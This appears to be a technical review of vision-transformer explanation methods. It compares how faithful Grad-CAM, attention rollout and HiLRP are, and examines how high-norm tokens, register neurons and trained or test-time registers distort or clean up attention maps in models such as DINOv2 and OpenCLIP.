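The study mainly claims that HiLRP conserves relevance where extended AttnLRP does not, but the proof covers only the relevance of tokens. At the pixels, HiLRP's relevance adds up to between 13 and 77 percent of the logit on the five models tested for this, because the rules for the first layers do not conserve it exactly. Extended AttnLRP still located the object well when its relevance added up to zero, so good localization doesn't show that relevance is conserved. It remains unclear whether conserving relevance better makes a heatmap more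 faithful, because the comparison with Shapley values left out extended AttnLRP.

The HiLRP study and the controlled benchmark share a lead author and many identical scores, so the study is not an independent check on the benchmark. They also disagree about why Grad-CAM fails on EfficientViT. The HiLRP study attributes the failure to a missing final feature map, but the benchmark reports a check that found a 7 by 7 map with features that vary little across positions.

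The benchmark also measured how well the ranking of methods on one model predicts their ranking on another. The average rank correlation between models was 0.35, and between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 it was only 0.17. These figures may exaggerate the disagreement, because the ranks come from the Pointing Game, where eight of 11 methods scored at least 0.92 on ResNet-50. The order of those eight depends on a few images, so it would be unstable even between similar models. The models also range in size from about 9 million to 88 million parameters, so architecture isn't the only possible cause of the disagreement.

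### Wafer maps and photographs of defects

*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* ran deletion tests on two datasets and got opposite results for rollout. The first dataset contains wafer maps, small images that show which chips on a silicon disc failed. The model has to recognize which of nine patterns a map shows, such as a ring or a scratch. The researchers trained a small transformer, ViT-Tiny, from scratch and deleted pixels by setting them to zero, the value of the empty background.

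The second dataset, MVTec AD, has photographs of products and materials such as carpet, leather and metal nuts. Here the researchers fine-tuned models pretrained on ImageNet to decide whether a photograph shows a defect. They again deleted pixels by setting them to zero. The table gives the deletion areas for ViT-Tiny.

| Order of removal | Wafer maps | MVTec AD |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.093 | 0.656 |
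| Attention rollout | 0.221 | 0.770 |
| Last-layer attention | 0.367 | 0.857 |
| Random | 0.480 | not reported |
| Grad-CAM | 0.492 | not reported |

(The rollout figure for wafer maps comes from one training run. Over three runs it was 0.211.)

The three methods tested on both datasets rank in the same order on each. The reversal appears only when rollout on ViT-Tiny is compared with Grad-CAM on other models. On wafer maps, Grad-CAM scored 0.440 on Swin-Tiny, 0.486 on a ResNet and 0.544 on a DenseNet, all much worse than rollout. On MVTec AD, its scores for the same models were 0.509, 0.413 and 0.671, all better than rollout. These comparisons change both the model and the method, so they can't show that rollout became less faithful than Grad-CAM.

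Resolution may explain part of the change. Swin's last feature map has 1/32 of the image's height and width. A 64 by 64 pixel wafer map therefore gives a 2 by 2 grid, so Grad-CAM can only show which quarter of the wafer matters. The photographs were 256 by 256 pixels, which gives an 8 by 8 grid. Rollout already had a 16 by 16 grid on the wafers.

The filler can also change the ranking. With the same models, heatmaps and images, using blur instead of zeros in the wafer test raised rollout's area from 0.221 to 0.693. Grad-CAM on the ResNet then ranked first with 0.559, and Swin ranked last with 0.700. Blur may leave enough of a small cluster of failed chips for the model to recognize it. The study gives no random-order score for blur, so even the top-ranked heatmap may be no better than chance.

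On MVTec AD, setting pixels to zero may create evidence instead of removing it. All the test photographs showed defects, and an artificial hole may look like another defect. The scores for RISE on the DenseNet fit this explanation. The deletion area was 0.938 and the insertion area was 0.937, so the model's confidence in its answer averaged about 94 percent whether the pixels RISE ranked highest were removed first or added first. RISE scores regions by hiding them, and it can't rank them well if hiding them has little effect.

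The study suggests other causes, including pretraining, the different task and the transformer's lower accuracy on MVTec AD (87 percent, averaged over the two classes, against 92 to 94 percent for the other models). Lower accuracy alone probably isn't the cause, since ViT-Tiny was also the least accurate model on the wafer maps, where rollout led. Rollout's lead there also didn't depend on the images that some models got wrong, as its area was 0.216 on the 140 images that all four models classified correctly. The experiments can't separate these causes, and the MVTec AD results come from a single training run.

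On MVTec AD, rollout had the worst deletion score of the four model-and-method pairs but the best overlap with the defects, 0.244 against 0.102 to 0.141 for Grad-CAM on the other models. The overlap score treats the highest-ranked half of each heatmap's pixels as highlighted. If a defect covers a tenth of the image, even a perfect ranking can score only 0.2, so the overlap scores are a weak measure of how precise the maps are.

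### Why the rankings conflict

The studies seem to disagree most about Grad-CAM on transformers. They used different measures, so the table shows each result beside its own chance level.

| Study | Model | Where Grad-CAM was applied | Measure | Score | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nishankar and colleagues | ViT-B/16 | Normalized input to the last block | Share inside outline (higher is better) | 0.56 | 0.18 |
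| *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* | DINOv3 slice model | Not stated | Deletion (lower is better) | 0.336 | 0.512 |
| Cedro and Chlebus | ViT-B/16 | Normalization before the last MLP | Top pixels inside outline (higher is better) | 0.313 | 0.297 |
| *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* | ViT-Tiny | Last encoder layer | Deletion (lower is better) | 0.492 | 0.480 |

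The two results near chance come from points in the network where the patch tokens of a [CLS] classifier may receive no gradient. The industrial study shows a blank Grad-CAM map for ViT-Tiny and describes this as expected for a transformer. A blank map can't rank patches, so Grad-CAM's score of 0.492 in that study probably reflects the choice of layer and is poor evidence against the method. Differences in layer choice may also explain why Chefer and colleagues found Grad-CAM much worse than rollout in deletion tests on ViT-B, while Jo and colleagues found it much better.

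Other conflicts come from the measures. Changing the filler changed the order of the results on wafer maps, and changing the localization measure removed most of Grad-CAM's apparent lead in the controlled benchmark. Grad-CAM's failure on EfficientViT, however, seems to be caused by the model, because it appears in the Pointing Game, the share of the heatmap inside the outline, and the agreement with Shapley values.

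Comparing rollout with last-layer attention is a fairer test, since both use the same model's attention weights. Rollout did better on wafer maps and MVTec AD, but the two were practically equal on breast scans, at 0.413 and 0.407.

For a standard ViT classifier, the deletion tests most strongly support class-specific methods that use gradients, including Grad-CAM at a layer where the patch tokens still affect the output. On breast scans, Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout clearly beat random order and both class-agnostic attention maps. Jo and colleagues' ImageNet results mostly agree, although Chefer and colleagues' class-specific method did worse than rollout on ViT-L.

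## What are the high-norm tokens that distort attention maps?

The attention maps of many vision transformers have a few isolated bright spots on plain sky, wall or grass, while the object stays dark. These spots usually fall on patches with high-norm tokens, which are vectors whose norm, or length, is several times that of the other tokens. Rollout and GAE start from the same attention weights, so the spots can appear in their maps too.

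### An object finder that failed on DINOv2

Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (*Vision Transformers Need Registers*, 2023) came across these tokens when LOST, a method for finding objects without labels, did badly with DINOv2 after working well with DINO. LOST counts how many other patches in the image each patch resembles. Background usually covers more of the image than the object does, so the patch with the fewest matches probably lies on the object. LOST starts there, adds similar patches that also have few matches, and draws a box around the connected region.

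On PASCAL VOC 2007, LOST found an object in 61.9 percent of images with DINO but only 35.3 percent with DINOv2. This was surprising because small models trained on DINOv2's patch tokens are very good at outlining objects and estimating depth.

DINO's attention maps were clean, but those of DINOv2, OpenCLIP and DeiT-III (a later version of DeiT) had isolated peaks in the background.

### How six patches can hide an object

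An invented example shows why a few peaks make the rest of a map unreadable. An image has 256 patches, whose attention weights add up to 1 if we ignore the attention that [CLS] gives itself. Six background patches get a weight of 0.1 each, 50 patches on a dog get 0.004 each, and the other 200 get 0.001 each.

The dog's patches still get four times as much attention as the ordinary background. But when software rescales the map to run from 0 to 1, the six peaks become 1, the background becomes 0, and the dog becomes (0.004 − 0.001)/(0.1 − 0.001), or about 0.03, which is almost black. Without the six peaks, the dog would appear at full brightness.

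The peaks also distort measurements. Caron and colleagues make object masks from the patches that hold 60 percent of the attention. In this example, such a mask would contain only the six background patches and miss the dog.

Capping the highest weights brings the dog back, but it conceals that [CLS] gave 60 percent of its attention to six patches of background. It also cannot undo the effect of the peaks on the average over heads. If head $h$ gives a share $m_h$ of its attention to high-norm tokens and divides the rest among the other patches in proportions $p_h(j)$, the averaged weight of an ordinary patch $j$ is

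$$\bar a_j=\frac1H\sum_{h=1}^{H}(1-m_h)\,p_h(j).$$

A head that puts 90 percent of its attention on high-norm tokens has an eighth of the influence of a head that puts 20 percent there, even with the peaks capped. Darcet and colleagues found the peaks in every head of a large DINOv2 model, but they were much stronger in some heads than in others.

### Measurements on DINOv2

To find out what set these patches apart, Darcet and colleagues measured the length of every output patch token in DINOv2-g, the largest DINOv2 model, which has 40 layers. Most lengths were between 0 and 100, but a small, separate group was far longer. They chose a cutoff of 150 by hand, and 2.37 percent of the tokens exceeded it. That is about six of the 256 patch tokens this model produces for an image of 224 by 224 pixels.

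Wang, Zhang and Salzmann (2024), in *SINDER*, measured the same model on 500 ImageNet photographs and found an average length of 434.0 for the high-norm tokens and 57.6 for the others. The high-norm tokens within a photograph also pointed in nearly the same direction. The average angle between two of them was 3.1 degrees, compared with 72.8 degrees for patch tokens in general. A small group of patches that resemble one another and little else could easily mislead LOST, which looks for patches with few matches. (The direction also hardly changed from one photograph to the next, which makes it less clear what these tokens can contain.)

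In DINOv2-g, the high-norm tokens separate from the other tokens around layer 15 of 40, and they appear only after a third of the training. Darcet and colleagues also compared six sizes of DINOv2, from Tiny to giant, and found high-norm tokens only in the three largest. *DINOv3* (2025), which describes the successor family, reports that they appeared again in a model with 7 billion parameters, mostly in the background.

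The attention peaks appear right after the high-norm tokens do. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) tracked token norms and attention through the layers. The norms jumped at layer 17 in the 24-layer DINOv2-L and at layer 6 in the 12-layer OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, and strong attention from [CLS] to a few patches began right afterward.

Maps from earlier layers may look clean for a different reason. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) reports which token receives the most attention in each layer of DINOv2-L, DINOv2-g and a large OpenCLIP model. In the early layers it was [CLS], and in deeper layers it was a patch. An attention map shows only patches, so a peak on [CLS] does not appear in it.

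### Where they occur

High-norm tokens tend to sit on patches that look like their surroundings. Darcet and colleagues compared each patch with its four neighbors after the model turned the pixels into tokens but before attention mixed them. The patches that later became high-norm were much more similar to their neighbors than other patches were to theirs. A model can probably lose the details of one such patch without losing much information about the image.

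High-norm tokens are also more common near the edges of the image, where photographs usually show background. At some positions, more than 20 percent of the tokens were high-norm. Part of this pattern arose because DINOv2's training code shrank the grid of position embeddings from 16 by 16 to 7 by 7 without smoothing, which produced vertical stripes of high-norm tokens. The stripes disappeared when Darcet and colleagues added smoothing to their own training runs.

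The exact positions of these tokens still vary with the image. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) found tokens with a few extreme entries in CLIP ViT-L and DINOv2 ViT-L, on different patches in each of four photographs.

### What the tokens contain

Darcet and colleagues used linear probes to find out what information the tokens hold. A linear probe is a simple model trained to predict a property from a token's vector while the vision transformer stays fixed. If the probe succeeds, the vector contains the information in an easily readable form.

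One probe, which predicted each patch's position in the image, was right for 41.7 percent of normal tokens and 22.8 percent of high-norm tokens, with average errors of 0.79 and 5.09 respectively. Another probe reconstructed the patch's pixels, with an error of 18.38 for normal tokens and 25.23 for high-norm tokens. The high-norm tokens had therefore lost much of the information about their own patch. These figures may exaggerate the loss. If each probe was trained on all the patch tokens together, only about one in 40 of its examples was a high-norm token, so errors on those tokens had little effect on its training.

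Image classification gave the opposite result. Darcet and colleagues trained a classifier on one token vector per image, picked at random from one of the two groups. The table gives the percentage of images it classified correctly.

| Dataset | Normal patch token | High-norm token | [CLS] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft models | 17.1 | 79.1 | 87.3 |
| Car models | 10.8 | 85.2 | 91.5 |
| Bird species | 18.6 | 84.9 | 91.3 |
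| ImageNet | 65.8 | 69.0 | 86.0 |
| CIFAR-10 (ten broad classes) | 97.1 | 99.3 | 99.4 |

A patch of empty sky doesn't show which model an aircraft is, so that information must have come from other patches. Darcet and colleagues infer that large, well-trained vision transformers learn to recognize redundant patches and reuse their tokens to store information about the whole image.

The gap in classification accuracy between high-norm and normal tokens was 62 percentage points for aircraft but only 3 for ImageNet. Normal tokens also contain a good deal of global information, since a random one was enough to pick the right ImageNet class out of 1,000 about two times in three. For DINOv2-L, Jiang and colleagues found a larger gap on ImageNet, with 84.5 percent accuracy for a high-norm token and 73.3 percent for a patch near the center of the image.

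A successful probe shows that high-norm tokens contain information, but not that the model's later layers use it. The claim that the model stores information in these tokens to retrieve it later therefore needs other evidence.

In *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) dispute the idea that high-norm tokens mainly hold global information. They used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a token's vector as a combination of a few learned features, and asked a language model to describe the image patches that activated each feature most. The features from high-norm tokens mostly involved background and texture. Removing the five most active ones lowered the cosine similarity between the model's later patch representations and the originals by only 0.31 percent.

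Varma and colleagues' evidence comes from layer 8 of DINOv2-small, however, and Darcet and colleagues had found no separate group of high-norm tokens in a model of that size. Varma and colleagues took the highest-norm 2.37 percent of tokens, a share copied from DINOv2-g, so they may have studied the upper end of an ordinary range. The descriptions are also a poor test of whether the tokens hold global information, because a token on a blank wall will get a description of a blank wall whatever its vector contains. A comparison with CLIP's text concepts did support the descriptions, but it used the same tokens.

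### Which findings hold in other models

A later reproduction repeated the probes on DINOv2-g and five smaller models, two of which, Swin and PVT, are not standard vision transformers. Each cell in the table gives the result for normal tokens, then for high-norm tokens.

| Model | Position, % correct | Pixel error (lower is better) | Image class, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-g | 45.5 / 7.6 | 337 / 926 | 50.0 / 68.3 |
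| DINOv2-S | 28.1 / 19.2 | 383 / 522 | 55.6 / 57.0 |
| DeiT-III-M | 7.5 / 7.1 | 801 / 1,506 | 69.2 / 79.0 |
| OpenCLIP-B | 6.8 / 8.2 | 573 / 984 | 59.2 / 69.5 |
| Swin-S | 19.4 / 13.4 | 3,945 / 3,687 | 74.1 / 76.2 |
| PVT-v2-b2 | 37.8 / 100.0 | 3,826 / 5,132 | 69.3 / 63.5 |

The original results hold for DINOv2-g, and the loss of pixel information holds for all four standard vision transformers. The classification advantage also appears in DeiT-III-M and OpenCLIP-B, at about 10 points each. DINOv2-S shows almost no advantage, which is consistent with its lack of a clear high-norm group.

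The claim that high-norm tokens contain less information about position is weaker for some models. In DeiT-III-M, the accuracy of position predictions from high-norm and normal tokens differs by only half a point, and in OpenCLIP-B the high-norm tokens did slightly better. But predictions from OpenCLIP-B's high-norm tokens were off by 6.38 patches on average, compared with 3.87 for normal tokens. Always guessing the center of the image would give an average error of 5.35 patches, so by that measure these tokens contain very little information about position.

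High-norm tokens also often, but not always, sit on redundant patches. In DINOv2-g, DeiT-III-M and OpenCLIP-B, they sat on patches that resembled their neighbors more than average. The difference was small in Swin-S and absent in PVT-v2-b2. In DINOv2-S, the highest-norm tokens sat on patches that resembled their neighbors less than average.

The size threshold holds for DINOv2, where the S and B models have clean norm maps, but it fails as a general rule. OpenCLIP-B and DeiT-III-M both have high-norm tokens with fewer than 300 million parameters, and the tokens in OpenCLIP-B have higher norms than those in the much bigger OpenCLIP-H. PVT-v2-b2 has a separate group of high-norm tokens with only 25 million parameters. *Registers in Small Vision Transformers* (Bach, Bakker and colleagues, 2025) also reports high-norm tokens in DeiT-III Small. Darcet and colleagues had already seen them in Base-size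 OpenCLIP and DeiT-III models, so their own results limited the threshold to DINOv2.

Whether a small model counts as having high-norm tokens can depend on the cutoff. In DeiT-III Small, most token norms lie between 200 and 900, with a tail that reaches 1,400 but no separate group of high values. Any cutoff in that tail is arbitrary. The norm map also looks noisy instead of having a few sharp peaks.

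Whether high-norm tokens appear depends on a model's training as well as its size. Darcet and colleagues found no artifacts in MAE, which learns by filling in hidden patches. They suspect this is because MAE's training doesn't require a summary of the whole image. That can't be the full explanation, because DINO's training does require one and DINO has no high-norm tokens either.

Swin and PVT divide information between high-norm and normal tokens differently from standard vision transformers. In Swin-S, probes on high-norm tokens predict position less accurately than probes on normal tokens, but do slightly better on pixels and image class. In PVT-v2-b2, high-norm tokens are worse for pixels and class but give perfect position accuracy, compared with only 37.8 percent for normal tokens. PVT's overlapping convolutions preserve spatial information, but this doesn't explain why normal tokens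 do so much worse. PVT's final grid has just 49 positions, and its high-norm tokens cluster in particular regions. If they occur in the same few places in every image, a probe could learn their positions easily.

### False peaks without high norms

Artifacts in attention maps often coincide with high-norm tokens, but the reproduction found that the two do not always appear together. Darcet and colleagues treated them as the same thing. In *SinkPruner*'s (2026) examples, which come from the image encoder of a multimodal language model, peaks in the attention maps line up with peaks in the norm maps.

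The last layer's attention map depends on the tokens that enter that layer, while a norm map shows the norms of the tokens that leave it. In DINOv2-L, Jiang and colleagues found that the maximum token norm drops so much in the last layer that they had to identify the high-norm tokens one layer earlier. A patch can therefore attract strong attention in the last layer but look ordinary in the norm map.

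A token's norm also has no direct effect on attention. Layer normalization rescales every token before the model computes queries and keys, so tokens with norms of 434 and 58 have roughly the same norm by the time the model computes attention. The peaks in the attention map must come from the token's direction, which determines its key. High-norm tokens tend to have an unusual direction because a few of their entries are huge, but a token with a lower norm could also have a key that attracts attention.

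The reproduction found several such mismatches inside the last layer. In DINOv2-S, some patches had unusually long keys, but most of those patches had outputs of ordinary length. In OpenCLIP-B, some patches had short queries, keys and values, but their outputs were among the longest. A patch with a short key can still receive a lot of attention because its score is close to zero. If the other patches score −3, the softmax gives it about 20 times as much weight as each of them.

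A bright spot may also contribute little to [CLS]. When Darcet and colleagues ran LOST on OpenCLIP, the false spots were visible in the keys and queries but not in the values, which are what attention passes on. Fesser and colleagues found that some heads in DINOv2-g attended strongly to a token whose value vector was less than a fifth of the usual length, while others, mostly in deeper layers, attended to a token with a value vector of ordinary length.

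Masking the high-norm tokens doesn't necessarily remove the peaks from the attention map. *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025) reports that when these tokens are masked, other patch tokens that had looked normal develop extremely high norms and start attracting attention instead. This could also distort a deletion test, because removing the brightest patches may create new peaks on patches that the heatmap ranked low.

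Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, found misplaced peaks in a model without high-norm tokens. They scored each patch by the cosine similarity between its output token and the output [CLS] vector, then checked whether the highest-scoring patch lay inside the box around the object. It did in 42.7 percent of ImageNet photographs for a label-trained ViT, which has high-norm tokens, and in 45.3 percent for DINO, which has none. For ResNets trained in the same two ways, the figures were 68.4 and 71.1 percent. Adding register tokens to the label-trained ViT removed its high-norm tokens but left its figure almost unchanged, at 41.5 percent.

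Shi and colleagues conclude that high norms are not the root cause of artifacts, but their result is about similarity maps, and DINO's attention maps remain clean. A background patch can resemble [CLS] without receiving much attention from it, so the same model can produce a clean attention map and a misleading similarity map for one photograph.

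## What creates high-norm tokens, and how do registers remove them?

A small number of neurons partway through the network create high-norm tokens by adding a few very large values to certain patch tokens. Later layers then direct much of their attention to those patches. Registers are extra tokens that receive these large values in place of the patch tokens. Engineers can train a model with registers from the start or add them to a trained model.

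### A handful of neurons

In OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16, the largest patch-token norm jumps at layer 6, just before the attention peaks appear. Jiang and colleagues traced the jump to that layer's MLP by measuring this norm after each attention step and each MLP, and averaging it over 1,000 ImageNet images.

An MLP in ViT-B turns a token's 768 numbers into 3,072 intermediate numbers and then back into 768. Each intermediate number is the activation of one neuron. If $a_n(x)$ is the activation of neuron $n$ on token $x$, and $w_n$ is the vector of weights from that neuron to the output, the MLP adds

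$$\sum_n a_n(x)\,w_n$$

to the token, apart from a constant. The token becomes very long if several neurons are strongly active and their output vectors point the same way. For example, ten neurons with activations of 8 and output vectors of length 1 add a vector of length 80 if the output vectors are parallel, but only about 25 if they are at right angles to one another.

Fewer than ten neurons in layer 6 had consistently large activations on the patch with the highest norm. These neurons were active at the positions of all the high-norm tokens in an image and almost nowhere else. Some neurons in earlier layers were already active at the same positions before the norms rose. In DINOv2-L, fewer than 25 neurons in layer 17 behaved this way.

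Jiang and colleagues call them register neurons and find them with a simple search:

1. Run the model on a set of images and mark every patch token whose norm exceeds a cutoff, which is 75 for OpenCLIP.
2. For each neuron in the layers before the jump, average its activation over the marked positions and then over the images.
3. Keep the neurons with the highest averages.

For OpenCLIP, they kept ten neurons out of about 18,000 in those layers. For DINOv2-L, they used a cutoff of 150, included layer 17 in the search, and kept 45 neurons. The method needs no training, but someone has to choose these settings for each model.

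### Moving the peaks to other patches

The search selects neurons that are active where norms are high, so the correlation alone doesn't show that these neurons cause the high norms. They might only respond to whatever does. To test this, Jiang and colleagues changed the activations while the model processed an image. For each register neuron, they copied its highest activation in the image to a chosen patch and set its activation to zero everywhere else.

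The chosen patch became the high-norm token and received the strong attention from [CLS], while the norms of the other patches stayed low. The peaks could also be arranged in the shape of a heart. Changing neurons in layer 5 and earlier was enough, because the neurons in layer 6 then changed too.

The same intervention on randomly chosen neurons had little effect. Copying the register neurons' large activations into random neurons did not help either, so creating a high-norm token depends on the neurons' output vectors as well as on large activations. In layer 5, the output vectors of the register neurons examined have large weights in the same few of their 768 entries, unlike those of random neurons. This matches the few extreme entries that earlier work found in the high-norm tokens of CLIP and DINOv2.

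This is causal evidence that these neurons control where high-norm tokens appear, because the peaks moved with the activations while the image and the model's weights stayed the same. But it doesn't explain why the neurons normally become active on plain background. That depends on the tokens they receive. Earlier attention layers and the position embeddings shape those tokens, and Jiang and colleagues did not study their influence.

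The intervention can also hide parts of an image from the model. CLIP often misclassifies a photograph if someone writes the name of another class on the object. On about 1,000 such photographs, the written word fooled CLIP 50.5 percent of the time. Moving the high-norm tokens onto the text reduced this to 7.5 percent, about the same as painting over the text with its average color (7.6 percent). A patch that becomes high-norm therefore seems to lose its content, and the model does not appear to save that content elsewhere.

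### Why silencing the neurons lowers accuracy

Setting the register neurons to zero at every token removes the high-norm peaks, but it also lowers the zero-shot ImageNet accuracy (accuracy without training on ImageNet) of OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 from 71.3 to 55.6 percent. This suggests that high-norm tokens do more than spoil attention maps. The loss is 15.7 percentage points, which Jiang and colleagues describe as a drop of about 20 percent, relative to the original accuracy.

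The softmax probably explains this. A head's attention weights must sum to one, even when no patch is relevant to the head. Suppose a high-norm token has a score of 8 and 196 other tokens have scores of 0. The high-norm token gets about 94 percent of the attention, and each of the others gets 0.03 percent. Without it, each of the others gets 0.51 percent, about 16 times as much. The head then adds the full average of the ordinary patches, where before it added almost nothing from them, and the later layers were not trained to handle that change.

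Jiang and colleagues tested a replacement that isn't a token at all. They silenced the neurons and gave every head one constant key $k'$ and one constant value $v'$. If $s_{ij}$ is the scaled score between tokens $i$ and $j$, and $s'_i$ is the score between token $i$ and $k'$, the head's output becomes

$$o_i=\frac{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}v_j+e^{s'_i}v'}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}+e^{s'_i}} .$$

Both constants came from moving the peaks to an extra token and averaging that token's keys and values over 1,000 images. Accuracy returned to 71.3 percent, and no high-norm tokens appeared in any layer.

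The constants are the same for every image, so they cannot store information about any particular one. This is evidence against the idea that the model stores image information in high-norm tokens and needs to retrieve it later. At least for this model and task, the later layers seem to need somewhere to direct their attention, regardless of what is stored there.

Language models also direct a large share of their attention to a few tokens, often the first one in the text, which researchers call attention sinks. As in vision transformers, a few extremely large activations appear before the attention sinks do, but their scale differs. Jiang and colleagues note that the largest activations in vision transformers are usually below 500, while those in language models can be 10,000 times the average. A language model can use the start of the text every time, whereas a vision transformer without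 registers uses patches whose positions depend on the image.

### A direction fixed by the weights

*SINDER* had already proposed a different explanation, based on the direction of the high-norm tokens. In DINOv2-g, the average high-norm tokens of two photographs are only 5.5 degrees apart, so Wang and colleagues asked whether the model's weights alone determine the direction.

Their idea comes from the power method in linear algebra. Repeatedly multiplying a vector by the same matrix turns it toward the direction that the matrix stretches most. For example, suppose each of 20 layers multiplies a vector's first entry by 1.2 and its second by 0.9. The vector (1, 5) becomes about (38, 0.6). Its angle from the first axis falls from 79 degrees to less than 1 degree, and its length grows more than sevenfold.

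A transformer layer is not a matrix, so Wang and colleagues approximated it with one. They imagined an input with a single token, so that the attention weight is always 1, and left out the division in layer normalization. This turns the attention step into a matrix $A$. For the MLP, they fed 100,000 random vectors through its nonlinear part and fitted a linear map, which gave a matrix $C$. With the residual connections, layer $\ell$ and the first $i$ layers become

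$$E_\ell=(I+C_\ell)(I+A_\ell),\qquad G_i=E_i\cdots E_1 .$$

The leading left singular vector of $G_i$ is the output direction that this product stretches most. From about layer 20 of DINOv2-g, this vector, which is computed without any images, was very close to the measured direction of the high-norm tokens. Agreement by chance is very unlikely, because two random vectors with 1,536 dimensions, as in this model, would be almost at right angles. Reducing the largest singular values of the weights also reduced the norms, though reducing them too much damaged the patch tokens.

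This account predicts the direction, but a linear map treats every token the same way, so it cannot explain why only about 2 percent of patches become high-norm. The register neurons could explain that selection, because they are active only at certain patches. The two explanations are therefore compatible, and if they describe the same process, the neurons' output vectors should point largely along the singular vector.

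High-norm tokens could hold information about the image even though they all point in almost the same direction, so Wang and colleagues go too far when they conclude from that direction that the tokens contain essentially none. Two vectors of length 434, the average for these tokens, differ by a vector of length 42 when they are 5.5 degrees apart. An ordinary token has an average length of 58, so the difference leaves plenty of room for information about the image. This may be how linear probes can classify images from high-norm tokens.

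### Registers trained from the start

Darcet and colleagues did not know about register neurons when they proposed their remedy. They added $N$ register tokens to the input, each starting from a learned vector that is the same for every image:

$$z_0=[\,x_{\mathrm{CLS}};\ r_1,\dots,r_N;\ x_1,\dots,x_{196}\,].$$

With four registers, a ViT-B/16 processes 201 tokens instead of 197. The registers take part in attention and pass through every MLP like the other tokens, and the model discards them at the output. The training objective doesn't specify what they should contain. The Memory Transformer, an earlier language model for translation, used extra tokens in the same way.

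Darcet and colleagues trained DINOv2 ViT-L with 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 registers. One register was enough to remove the visible artifacts from the attention maps and bring most of the improvement in segmentation and depth estimation. Those two tasks seemed to have an optimal number of registers, while ImageNet accuracy improved with more. The researchers chose four, which add less than 2 percent to the computation, compared with up to 6 percent for 16.

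They then trained three kinds of model with and without registers. Each table cell gives the result without registers first. Object discovery is the percentage of PASCAL VOC 2007 images in which LOST, the method that had failed on DINOv2, located an object correctly. For segmentation, a linear classifier labels the patches, and the score is the average overlap between the labeled regions and the correct ones.

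| Model | Object discovery | Segmentation (ADE20k) | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 ViT-L | 35.3 / 55.4 | 46.6 / 47.9 | 84.3 / 84.8 |
| DeiT-III ViT-B | 11.7 / 27.1 | 38.9 / 39.1 | 84.7 / 84.7 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 38.8 / 37.1 | 26.6 / 26.7 | 78.2 / 78.1 |

Registers removed the high-norm patch tokens from all three models, but object discovery improved in only two. OpenCLIP probably did not improve because LOST used OpenCLIP's value vectors, which already lacked the false spots. Even with registers, DINOv2 scored below the 61.9 percent that LOST achieved with DINO.

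The high norms moved to the registers, and so did the information about the image. On the aircraft dataset, a classifier using one high-norm token from a model without registers was 73.3 percent accurate, and one using the register from a one-register model was 71.1 percent accurate. The ordinary patch tokens hardly changed. A probe predicted their positions with 66.3 percent accuracy in a model without registers and 65.8 percent in a model with four.

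Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), whose reproduction *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* separated high-norm tokens from attention artifacts, also tested registers on the published DINOv2 models. Registers cleaned the attention maps of DINOv2-g. The versions with registers were also slightly more accurate on ImageNet at all four sizes. Accuracy rose from 81.15 to 81.65 percent for the small model and from 86.90 to 87.29 percent for the giant one.

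The Small and Base models have no distinct high-norm tokens, so removing such tokens can't explain the gain at those sizes. The registers may help in another way, or the difference may come from separate training runs. Giving the registers to the final classifier did not clearly help. The Base model reached 85.07 percent accuracy with [CLS] and the average patch token, and 84.92 percent with the registers added.

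### Registers added to a finished model

Retraining a large model is expensive, and many published models have no version with registers. Jiang and colleagues' test-time registers move the activation peaks out of the image tokens without changing the model's weights. The method adds one token of zeros to the input, copies each register neuron's highest activation into that token during the forward pass, and sets the neuron to zero at all other tokens.

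On DINOv2-L, this worked about as well as training with registers on most measures. The last two rows of the table show how closely a mask made from the attention map matches hand-drawn outlines.

| Measure | No registers | Trained registers | Test-time register |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy, % | 86.3 | 86.7 | 86.3 |
| Segmentation (ADE20k), % | 48.2 | 49.1 | 49.1 |
| Depth error (lower is better) | 0.387 | 0.382 | 0.378 |
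| Object discovery, VOC 2007, % | 32.2 | 56.2 | 53.8 |
| Attention map, overlap with outline, % | 38.3 | 33.9 | 38.9 |
| Attention map, pixels correct, % | 87.6 | 91.4 | 87.6 |

The large gain is again in object discovery. The attention maps improved much less than their appearance suggests. With trained registers, the mask classified more pixels correctly but overlapped less with the object than the mask from the original, spotted map did. With a test-time register, the overlap rose by only 0.6 points. A map without false peaks can still outline the object poorly, and these scores don't measure whether it shows what the model used.

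On OpenCLIP, the test-time register raised the overlap from 34.7 to 40.0 percent but lowered the share of correct pixels from 76.0 to 74.2. Zero-shot accuracy did not change, and object discovery rose only from 30.8 to 30.9 percent.

One test-time register was enough, since spreading the activations over five gave the other tokens nearly the same update in the last attention layer (cosine similarity 0.985). Trained registers seem to do a little more. When Jiang and colleagues replaced four trained registers with a single token made from their largest entries, the similarity was 0.834, so most, but not all, of the effect of trained registers comes from the large entries.

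The same procedure works in multimodal models, which pass patch tokens to a language model. In LLaVA-Llama-3-8B, high-norm tokens from the image encoder also caused false peaks in the language model's attention to the image. A test-time register removed them, and the average score on eight benchmarks stayed at 46.2.

### Repairing the patch tokens by fine-tuning

Wang and colleagues' method, also called SINDER, changes the model's weights instead of adding tokens. It finds patch tokens whose directions are unusually close to the predicted one and trains the model to make each resemble a weighted average of its neighbors in a 3 by 3 square. To preserve what the model has learned, the method splits each weight matrix into $USV^\top$ and adjusts only the singular values in $S$. It does not change the query and key matrices, and it trains at most ten layers at a time.

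When Wang and colleagues lifted this restriction and trained the biases and all the singular values together, the accuracy of a nearest-neighbor classifier on ImageNet fell from about 84 percent to 7 percent. Using the restricted version, they repaired DINOv2-g in about six hours on one V100 graphics card with 30,000 unlabeled ImageNet photographs.

| Measure | DINOv2-g | With trained registers | With SINDER |
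|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy, % | 86.53 | 87.10 | 86.29 |
| Segmentation with labels (ADE20k), % | 48.83 | 49.03 | 51.11 |
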